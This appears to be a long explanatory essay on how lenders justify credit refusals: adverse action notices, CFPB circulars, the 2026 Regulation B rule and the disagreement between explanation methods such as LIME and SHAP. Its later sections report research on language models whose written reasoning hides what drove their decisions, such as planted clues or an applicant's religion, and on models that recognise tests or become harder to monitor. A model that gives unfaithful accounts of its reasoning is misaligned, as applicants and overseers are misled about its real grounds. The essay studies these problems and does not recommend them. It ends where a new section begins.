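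The Senate committee expected the notice to deter discrimination, because lenders would have to explain their decisions. Selbst and Barocas think this works only against the most blatant cases. A lender that marks people down for their race would have to confess in the notice or lie, but one that deliberately uses a stand-in for race can avoid both. For example, it could refuse people who shop at certain stores because it knows that most of the customers belong to one ethnic group, and truthfully cite the stores as its reason.

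Most lenders that use statistical models probably do not intend to discriminate, but their models may still have a disparate impact, which nobody can detect from a single refusal. Selbst and Barocas conclude that the notice "simply provides no basis to bring a suit".

This is right about the evidence, but a notice can still start an investigation. An applicant who receives an odd reason can take it to a regulator, and the regulator can ask the lender for figures on all its applicants. The requirement may also have led some lenders to drop rules they would have been embarrassed to disclose. No notice would show this, so the deterrent effect is hard to measure.

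### Taylor's two scorecards

In 1980 Taylor described two scoring systems that are difficult to explain in a short list of reasons, although neither involved machine learning. The first, which was hypothetical, awarded points for eight facts about the applicant, including occupation, whether they owned or rented their home and whether they had a home phone.

Suppose an applicant falls one point short. One more point for any of the eight facts would have changed the decision, so each is as much a principal reason as the others. If the lender lists all eight, it ignores the official advice to list no more than four. If it lists four, it leaves out others that mattered just as much, and the applicant will probably assume that those did not count. Selbst and Barocas argue that a short account of the logic would be much more useful. The lender could tell the applicant that eight facts earned points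 and that the total was one too low.

Taylor's second scorecard was the real one described earlier, in which the points for length of residence fall and then rise again. An applicant who has lived at the same address for a year gets 30 points, nine fewer than someone who moved in last month. If this is a principal reason for refusing the loan, the lender need only write "length of residence".

The notice is accurate but misleading, because the applicant will naturally think that they have not lived there long enough and should wait. If they wait another year and reapply, they will get 27 points, three fewer than before. Moving house would raise their score to 39 at once, while staying would not get them to 39 for another six and a half years. The official commentary uses the same factor, length of residence, as its example of a reason that needs no further detail.

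A description of the logic would help here too, since the residence rules fit into a paragraph. A scorecard with 20 such factors would need several pages, and few applicants would read them. Selbst and Barocas see the same dilemma in any complex system, where an explanation either leaves out what matters to stay simple or overwhelms the reader by being complete.

### Choosing which reasons to give

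Even with a simple scorecard, a lender needs a method for deciding which factors were the principal reasons for a refusal. For example, an invented lender has a pass mark of 150 and scores four factors. One of them, credit utilisation, is the share of a person's available credit that they are already using. An applicant scores 117, which is 33 points too low.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average of applicants who just passed | Points below maximum | Points below average |
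|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| Credit utilisation | 37 | 70 | 40 | 33 | 3 |
| Account age | 20 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 5 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 117 | 250 | 160 | 133 | 43 |

One method ranks the factors by how many points the applicant lost on each compared with the maximum. This puts account age first, followed by payment history, utilisation and inquiries. Another method compares the applicant with people who barely passed. This moves inquiries from last place to first, ahead of payment history, account age and utilisation.

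The official commentary does not require any one method, but it describes two acceptable ones. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these. The commentary does not mention comparing the applicant's points with the maximum for each factor.

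There is a good argument for using averages. People who just passed averaged only 25 of the 60 points available for account age, so hardly anyone near the pass mark has old accounts, and the applicant's 20 points are not unusual. The applicant's 15 points for inquiries are unusually low, because people who just passed averaged 35. The sample letter for scoring systems also compares applicants, describing its reasons as those for which the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants".

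But fixing the first reason on the list would not necessarily change the decision. The method based on people who just passed puts inquiries first, yet full points for inquiries would add only 25 and bring the applicant to 142, which is still a refusal. Full points for any one of the other three factors would have been enough, with totals of 157 for account age, 152 for payment history and exactly 150 for utilisation.

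The list is still useful if the applicant acts on more than one item. If they matched the average scores for inquiries and payment history among applicants who narrowly passed, they would gain 35 points and pass with 152. This is more realistic than achieving a perfect payment history or having accounts that are decades old. But the lender does not have to state in the notice that the applicant needs to improve on both items, or by how much.

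The two methods in the commentary can also give different results. Suppose that all the lender's applicants, including those who passed easily, average 62 points for payment history, 47 for utilisation, 42 for account age and 30 for inquiries. The applicant is furthest below average on account age, by 22 points, followed by payment history at 17, inquiries at 15 and utilisation at 10. The first two reasons are the same as when measuring from the maximum. A lender that measures from the maximum might therefore be able to use these figures to defend its method, although the commentary does not define "substantially similar".

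With only four factors, the lender could avoid the problem by listing them all, but in a model with 50, the choice of method would determine which ones the applicant hears about. Every list could be accurate, since each would name factors that the lender scored and on which the applicant did badly. The lists would differ because each method compares the applicant with a different standard: a perfect score, people who barely passed, or everyone else.

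### Models built to produce reasons

Lenders have dealt with some of these difficulties by restricting their models. According to Selbst and Barocas, companies in regulated industries like credit and insurance spent decades using fairly few features and simple methods, partly so they could explain the results. Linear models were popular because their fixed weights make it easy to pick out the principal factors for a notice.

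Many lenders also impose monotonicity constraints, which the developer sets before training to specify the direction in which each input may move the score. For example, the developer may require that a longer time at the same address never lowers the score. If the model consists of decision trees, the training procedure rejects any branch that would break this requirement, even if that branch fits the past data better.

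This would have prevented the problem with Taylor's second scorecard. In a constrained model, "length of residence" can only mean that the applicant has not lived there long enough, and staying longer can never lower their score. Lenders can therefore generate reasons automatically without checking, for each applicant, whether a higher or lower value of a factor would have helped.

The constraint makes the model less accurate if the real pattern goes up and down. Perhaps people who had just moved repaid more reliably than those who had lived somewhere for two years. A constrained model could not reflect this, and would treat some good borrowers as worse risks than they were. The constraint also doesn't settle whether length of residence should matter at all.

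Monotonicity also doesn't settle which reason comes first when factors interact. A model might start every applicant at 170 points and require 150 for approval. It deducts 5 points for either high credit utilisation or several recent inquiries alone, but 40 in total when both are present. The model is monotonic because both factors only ever lower the score. An applicant with both scores 130 and is refused. Removing either factor would raise the score to 165, enough for the loan.

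The methods in the commentary subtract the applicant's points for each factor from an average. This model has no such points, because the effect of inquiries is 5 or 35 depending on whether the applicant also has high utilisation. The lender needs another rule for dividing up the 40 points, such as Shapley values, which would assign 20 to each factor. The resulting notice would list utilisation and inquiries, but the applicant could not tell from it that fixing either one was enough. A notice based on the four-factor scorecard would have the same form, but an applicant whose notice listed inquiries and payment history could not have passed by fixing inquiries alone.

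In 2018, Selbst and Barocas wrote that modern credit systems seemed less convoluted than Taylor's example, and that the notice laws were probably the reason. If so, the laws may have helped applicants more by keeping models simple than by requiring notices. Lenders may have given up some accuracy for this simplicity, though the hospital results suggest that the loss can be very small when the inputs are well understood.

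### The two circulars and their withdrawal

As lenders began to use more complicated models, the CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the notice requirement still applies when a lender's algorithm prevents it from identifying its specific reasons accurately. According to the circular, as quoted in ABA Banking Journal (2022), a lender could not justify breaking the law on the grounds that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

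A lender that cannot determine why its model refused an applicant cannot send a lawful notice, so it should not use the model for that decision. This makes the lender responsible for a model it cannot explain, which resembles Kroll's view that the people who choose a system have to answer for it.

The next question was how specific the reasons had to be. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that used data from outside the usual credit file, some of it from tracking people's behaviour, and then ticked the nearest reason on the sample checklist. The CFPB gave two examples of notices that would probably be unlawful:

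- A model refuses an applicant because of their profession, and the lender writes "insufficient projected income". The lender may believe that the profession predicts income, but the model scored the profession.
- A lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, and writes "purchasing history". It would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

The second example had a precedent. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the lender CompuCredit of reducing customers' credit because they had used their cards at places like pawn shops and night clubs.

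According to the circular, specific reasons matter more when a rule is strange, because lenders do not have to describe how a factor relates to repayment. Applicants must work out the connection themselves, and they cannot if the lender hides an unexpected factor behind a familiar phrase. But as with the browser rule, someone who learns that a night club visit lowered their limit still does not know whether night club customers default more often.

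The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The withdrawal did not change the notice requirement, because circulars were policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer law and imposed no legal duties on lenders. The statute still requires specific reasons and the official commentary requires accurate ones, with no exception for complex models.

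Much of the 2023 circular restated rules that remain in force. The appendix to Regulation B says that ticking "the closest identifiable factor" is not enough if the lender used a different one. For example, it says a lender that considers only bank references should cite "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a lender that scores applicants' professions but cites income.

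It is less clear how a court would treat "purchasing history", because the phrase is true but vague, and without the circular no official example about shopping data exists for comparison. Lenders can now more easily argue that such a phrase is specific enough. They also have less reason to expect a challenge from the CFPB, but state attorneys general can enforce federal consumer law too. Massachusetts has reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest over its automated lending.

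### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

For almost five decades, Regulation B recognised disparate impact as well as requiring notices. This gave applicants another protection against discriminatory models, since an individual notice cannot reveal disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that ended this recognition. It had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

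The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. Using a neutral criterion is now a violation only if the criterion works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

Four organisations sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026, asking it to strike down the rule. They are two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test their decisions for discrimination. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center article for lawyers who represent consumers, describes the lawsuit as pending.

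The act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected characteristics, and the main legal dispute is over what "on the basis of" means. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB reads the phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its actions. The CFPB considered the text clear enough that it did not need to consider the act's purpose.

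The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) replies that the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law, when it described barriers that "operate invidiously to discriminate on the basis of" race. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve Board relied on that history when it put the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. In 1995 and 1997, Congress considered but did not pass bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination.

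The passage from *Griggs* shows that "on the basis of" can describe effects, but not that it has to. The failed bills are weak evidence, since most bills fail for reasons largely unrelated to their merits. The history from 1976 and 1977 is stronger, because it shows what the legislators and the first regulator had in mind when they wrote the law. Its weight will depend on whether judges agree with the CFPB that the wording is clear without it. When Selbst and Barocas wrote, most of the federal appeals courts that had considered the question allowed disparate impact claims, but the Supreme Court had never decided it for this act. In 2015 it accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which does not expressly mention them either.

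The court may not need to rule on what the act means, because the plaintiffs also argue that the CFPB did not analyse costs and benefits properly, allowed only 32 days for comments, and acted under a director, Russell Vought, who had no lawful authority to hold the post. If they win on one of these grounds, the old regulation could return. If they lose on all of them, a refused applicant could still try to persuade another court that the act itself covers disparate impact.

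The rule may already have affected how lenders check their models. BLDS and SolasAI say in the National Fair Housing Alliance complaint that they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on fair lending analysis. Both have a financial interest in the case, and the complaint describes the losses only in general terms. But the claim is plausible, since a lender has less reason to pay for a test of its model's effects when those effects no longer count as a violation. Such tests produce figures for whole groups of people, which an adverse action notice leaves out.

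In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for protected characteristics when lenders use them to assess applicants, PYMNTS reported. Under the amended Regulation B, a lender that uses such records is at fault only if it intended to use them as a proxy. An applicant can learn from the notice that their rental history counted against them, but they would need the lender's internal records to show why the lender chose to score it.

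## Tests of whether a stated reason is the model's real reason

An adverse action notice helps an applicant only if its reasons are true. With the four-factor scorecard, anyone who has the card and the applicant's file can check the reasons by adding up points. A lender that uses 500 decision trees or a large neural network has no such card and usually relies on a post hoc method to find the reasons. Testing whether those reasons are faithful is hard, partly because several accounts of one refusal can all be correct.

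### How post hoc methods find a reason

LIME and SHAP are the two most popular methods. They use the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings, so they can be used with any kind of model (*Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025).

LIME is the method that revealed the snow behind the wolves. For a refused loan, it works as follows:

1. Make a large number of variants of the application, with a different income in one, an extra missed payment in another, and so on.
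2. Run the lender's model on every variant and record the scores.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how closely it resembles the real application.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the weighted results.
5. Report the inputs that count most in the simple model as the reasons.

The reasons therefore describe the simple model, and are true of the lender's model only where the two behave alike. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends measuring how accurately the simple model mimics the original on cases similar to the one being explained.

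SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The method needs a baseline, meaning another applicant, real or invented, for comparison. It starts with the baseline's details, replaces them with the refused applicant's one factor at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. A factor's effect can depend on which others have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. The share of factor i is

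φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of factors and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. With 20 factors there are more than a million sets to try, so software usually works from a sample.

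*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which applies Shapley values to adverse action reasons, identifies two complications. One is that the method combines data from two people and scores the result without checking that such a person could exist. For instance, the model's score for a 19-year-old with a 15-year credit history would mean little.

The result also depends on how the lender groups its factors. Suppose a thin credit file (one with few past accounts), several recent inquiries and high utilisation add 6 points of risk, but only when all three are present. Each factor gets a share of 2 points. If the lender combines the thin file and the inquiries into one factor called "credit history", that factor gets 3 points, although its two parts got 4 in total when counted separately.

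Counterfactual search tries altered versions of a rejected application and picks the one closest to the original that the model approves. It needs a common scale to compare changes in income with changes in debt, so it often divides each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. Suppose that either $200 more monthly income or $1,500 less debt would be enough for approval. If incomes typically vary by $800 and debts by $5,000, the distances are 0.25 and 0.30, so the applicant hears about income. In a town where incomes vary by only $500, the distance for income is 0.40, so the applicant hears about debt instead, even though the model is the same.

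### One refusal with several correct reasons

Suppose a model refuses applicants who have both a thin credit file and high credit utilisation, and approves everyone else. An output of 1 means refusal and 0 means approval.

Suppose a refused applicant has a thin file and high utilisation, and the baseline has neither. Adding the thin file to the baseline first leaves the output at 0, and then adding high utilisation moves it to 1. In the reverse order, the output moves to 1 only after adding the thin file. Each factor changes the output in one of the two orders, so each gets half the attribution for the refusal.

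If the baseline instead has a long credit file and high utilisation, setting utilisation to the applicant's value makes no difference, because it is also high. Changing the long file to the applicant's thin one moves the output from 0 to 1, whichever factor is changed first, so the whole change is attributed to the thin file. If the baseline had a thin file and low utilisation, the whole change would be attributed to utilisation.

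A counterfactual search finds that changing either factor would reverse the refusal. LIME's answer depends on how widely it looks. If it gives all four kinds of applicant equal weight, the best linear fit is

−¼ + ½ (thin file) + ½ (high utilisation)

which is wrong by a quarter for everybody. If it gives almost no weight to people with neither problem, because they resemble the applicant least, both coefficients rise to about 1.

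| Method | Thin file | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline with neither problem | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley values, baseline with high utilisation | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline with a thin file | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, wide neighbourhood | ½ | ½ |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | about 1 | about 1 |
| Counterfactual search | Changing it is enough | Changing it is enough |

The Shapley and counterfactual results are all exactly right about the model, but they would produce different notices. A lender might reasonably defend the high-utilisation baseline, for example by arguing that most people who barely pass have long files and large card balances. Its notice would then give "thin credit file" as the only reason. The applicant might spend years building a file when paying off a card could have got them the loan within a month or two.

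A similar problem can affect real notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, have proposed choosing the reasons in adverse action notices by Shapley value, and the bank has applied for a patent on the procedure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) tests the procedure on an invented applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally between history and utilisation, giving each 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor.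 If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit report, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how much the output changes when each one is changed alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a model applies a single penalty for having either or both of two problems, and an applicant has both, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

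Tests of faithfulness have the same difficulty, as Shanklin and colleagues show for several standard ones. The comprehensiveness test removes the stated reasons from the input and measures how far the score falls. The sufficiency test keeps only the stated reasons and measures how much of the score remains. Suppose the two-factor model refuses only applicants with both problems, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. As a reason for refusal, "thin credit file" does perfectly on comprehensiveness, because the model would approve the loan if the file were not thin. It fails on sufficiency, because a thin file alone does not lead to refusal. If the model refused applicants with either problem, the same reason would fail on comprehensiveness and do perfectly on sufficiency for an applicant with both.

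Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" does not fully specify what it must do, and that the rest depends on its purpose. For adverse action notices, they favour a baseline close to the approval threshold, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a baseline, but their own example uses a much stronger applicant as the baseline, at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

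This recommendation is sensible, but it does not settle the two-factor case. A person with only a thin file and a person with only high utilisation are both one change away from refusal, and the refusal is attributed entirely to a different factor depending on which person is the baseline. The lender would have to use both baselines, or tell the applicant that changing either factor would be enough to avoid refusal.

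### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the first systematic evidence on how often explanation methods differ. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 said they had often seen them give different reasons for the same prediction. The researchers then applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for tables, text and photographs. Gradients measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. The tables contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and twenty about each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

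For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants. They disagreed even more about a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. The gradient methods, which ranked single pixels, disagreed strongly with one another, and one pair had a correlation of 0.001.

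Some of the apparent agreement on the defendants' data means little, because the researchers compared the top five facts out of only seven. Any two such lists must share at least three facts, and random lists would share 3.6 on average. Some disagreement is also expected, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. The researchers had no independent record of the models' true reasons, so they could not determine which methods were wrong.

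In a further study, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked or did research in the field and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) found similar differences in a setting closer to banking. It compared the six features that LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees, each gave analysts for the same transactions. LIME and SHAP shared 41% of their features, or about two and a half of the six. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53%, but LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%.

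The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of pairs, the two models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8% they had none of the three in common. The first figure includes pairs with only one different feature, which is a small difference but can be an important one. In census data on people's incomes, sex could be among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a boosted-tree model, even when both made the same prediction about a person. An auditor who relied on these lists would suspect discrimination only in the logistic regression. Explanations can disagree in this way even if they are all faithful, because the models may reach the same prediction in different ways.

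*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) responds to the disagreement by recommending that users choose a method to suit the task. It shows that LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods all fit a simple function to the model in a neighbourhood around one case, but define that neighbourhood differently. It also proves that no single method can fit every model well in every neighbourhood. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that the explanation methods agree.

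However, agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they are faithful. In the two-factor example, LIME with a wide neighbourhood and Shapley values with the first baseline both assign each factor a value of one half. The applicant could not learn from either result that changing just one factor would be enough to change the decision.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

A developer looking for faults in a model can try several explanation methods and learn something from each, but a loan applicant sees only the explanation the lender sends. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference is decisive. The lender and the applicant have opposed interests, and the lender chooses the model, the method, the baseline and the settings, so it can pick the combination that produces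 the reasons hardest to dispute. Because several explanations are correct, the applicant cannot show that the lender picked the wrong one. Research cited by Krishna and colleagues also shows that developers can build models that mislead explanation methods.

Bordt and colleagues add that outsiders cannot check an explanation without some access to the model. If a regulator has that access, it can test the model for discrimination directly and hardly needs the explanation.

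The law can limit the lender's choice. A regulator could require every lender to use the same method and type of baseline, or at least require each lender to fix them in advance and apply them to every applicant. Either rule would stop a lender from picking the most convenient reason for each applicant, though under the second it could still pick a convenient method at the start. The official commentary on Regulation B already narrows the choice of comparison but does not prescribe a single one.

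The argument about regulators is persuasive for discrimination, but less so for mistakes about individuals. An applicant would not learn from a test of the whole model that a credit agency had recorded the wrong card balance, but might learn it from an explanation, even one that the lender chose for its own convenience.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, raise objections that apply even to an honest lender. Both kinds of explanation pick out a few factors from many, and both depend on assumptions that are often false:

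- A change in a factor corresponds to something the person can do. Someone who needs $200 more a month may have to change jobs, which would reduce their length of employment and could lower their score again.
- The data alone can show which changes are small. An extra $200 may be easy for a person who can work overtime and impossible for a person who cares for a parent.
- The rest of the person's life does not matter. Extra earnings might qualify someone for a loan but cost them a benefit.
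- The model is stable and simple. The lender may retrain it before the applicant returns, a higher value may not always help, and the outcome may be an interest rate instead of a yes or no.

They also point out that whoever selects the factors gains power over the applicant, because people will act on what the lender tells them. To choose helpful factors, a lender would need to know much more about each applicant's life, which would reduce the applicant's privacy.

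The lender can partly remedy some of these problems. It can offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose the easiest, so it does not need to know about the applicant's overtime or parents. It can also promise to honour a counterfactual for, say, six months, even if the model changes. Both remedies place some burden on the lender, and it can meet the notice requirement without them.

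Babic and Cohen (2023) make a more basic objection in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. People who ask for the reasons behind a decision receive the output of a second algorithm, run afterwards to make sense of the first one's decision. In their view, this output cannot reveal the actual reasons, help people plan or support a judgement of blame. They would prefer lawmakers to choose openly between a model that people can read and a black box that may be more accurate.

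This criticism applies to LIME, which describes a substitute model. It applies less to counterfactuals, because the search for them runs the lender's own model. If that model approves the application once utilisation is lower, this is a fact about the model, and anyone with permission to run it can repeat the test. Zerilli's defence of simplified explanations also applies here, as long as the explanations correctly predict the model's other decisions.

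Babic and Cohen are still right that a true counterfactual may not be the reason anyone had in mind. In the two-factor example, "Lower utilisation would have been enough" is true, and so is the same statement about the credit file. But a counterfactual is at least a definite statement that someone can test. No one can test "Utilisation was the most important factor" until the lender discloses what it compared the applicant with.

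### Reasons written by language models

A lender can also ask a language model to assess an application and give its reasons. The model may produce several paragraphs of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before its decision. This reasoning reads like an explanation, but it is also model output, and nobody can follow the calculation across billions of parameters that produces each word. The reasoning therefore needs testing too.

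In most tests, researchers plant a clue in the question and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour option A and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Clues of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

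Later models write much longer reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning disclosed the hint was often below 20%. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), further training to give correct answers improved disclosure at first, but the improvement soon stopped. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

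More recent work shows that disclosure depends on where the clue appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions without a single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each test included a clue to the user's own views, either in the user's message or in material the model had apparently looked up, such as emails or browsing history. Some clues stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it.

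The researchers required the reasoning to record a decision to adapt the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models met this standard more often when the preference was in the user's message than when the same wording was in the retrieved material. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. All 15 also met the standard more often when the preference was explicit. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and retrieved material by at most 7 points.

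Suppose a model's answers follow a clue in half of all cases, and its reasoning discloses this in 60% of those. Then in a fifth of all cases, the answer follows the clue without disclosure. A lender's AI agent that looks up bank records and emails would be in the less favourable position, because most of its information about an applicant would come from retrieved material.

Another test compares what a model writes when it reaches opposite answers to the same question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that the reasoning steps usually stayed very similar and only the final attribution changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did. Similar text does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because two judges can recite the same facts and weigh them differently. But someone who reads only one version would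 have little chance of working out what decided the answer.

### Hidden factors in loan and hiring decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on the kinds of decision that the law regulates. The models decided whether to interview 1,336 job candidates, approve 2,500 synthetic loan applications and accept 1,500 synthetic university applications.

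A separate language model read 30 applications from each set and suggested factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the system produced two versions of an application meant to differ only in that factor, such as one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It then counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If a factor has no effect, chance should change decisions about equally often in both directions, so a clear imbalance is evidence of influence. The researchers discarded any factor that the models cited as a consideration in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

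These are the hidden factors they found in the loan decisions:

| What the model favoured | Models affected | Increase in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Signs of proficient English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| A formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
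| Minority religions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both decisions, treating it as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and a minor one in the approval, and did not cite religion in either. Among all pairs in which the sentence about religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited it.

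If the lender copied its reasons from the refusal, the notice would say that the applicant had too much debt. The applicant could check the debt figure and find it correct. The ratio may well have counted too, as in the two-factor example, but the notice would omit religion, on which federal law forbids lenders to discriminate. A single changed decision could be due to chance. The evidence for an effect of religion comes from 2,500 pairs of applications, which no refused applicant could assemble.

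The hiring results were similar in size. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with the 6 to 12 points that earlier researchers found on the same job applications. The direction of these effects may partly reflect details that accompany a name, such as a stereotypically male or female occupation. The researchers caution that a hidden factor is not necessarily unlawful, and describe their findings as candidates for further investigation.

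The method can only find factors that the first model suggests. When the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants, the test detected 85% of these planted biases. The test also counts a factor as disclosed even if the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. If the background did affect the decision, that statement would be false, but the test would not report a hidden factor, so it may overstate how fully such a model discloses its reasons.

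All seven models date from 2025. Newer models may have different biases, but there is little reason to expect their written reasoning to be more complete. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

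### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to bypass the model's written reasons by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate these numbers into sentences. They train one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Closer reconstructions score better, and a close reconstruction is difficult if the description leaves out most of the information.

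The method can reveal things that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden motive and had an automated investigator look for it. The investigator found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the method's descriptions, and in less than 3% without them.

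The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention details, such as a white jacket, that do not appear in the text the model was reading. Anthropic can catch these errors by checking the text, but it cannot check a description of the model's reasoning in the same way. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. Producing the descriptions also takes too much computation to do for every word of a long document.

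Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

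Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these tools' descriptions can include traits the model had inferred from the context, such as a user's gender or occupation. In a disputed loan case, finding the applicant's religion in the activations would show that the model had registered it, which is unsurprising if the application mentions it, but not that it changed the decision. To test that, an investigator would still have to change the religion in many applications and rerun the model, which requires permission to use the model but no access to its activations.

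## A refused phone contract in Austria: explaining the procedure

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but they don't have to disclose their rules. In the European Union, someone turned down by an automated system can also ask how it reached the result. The leading ruling on what the answer must contain came from a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

### The customer with a very good score

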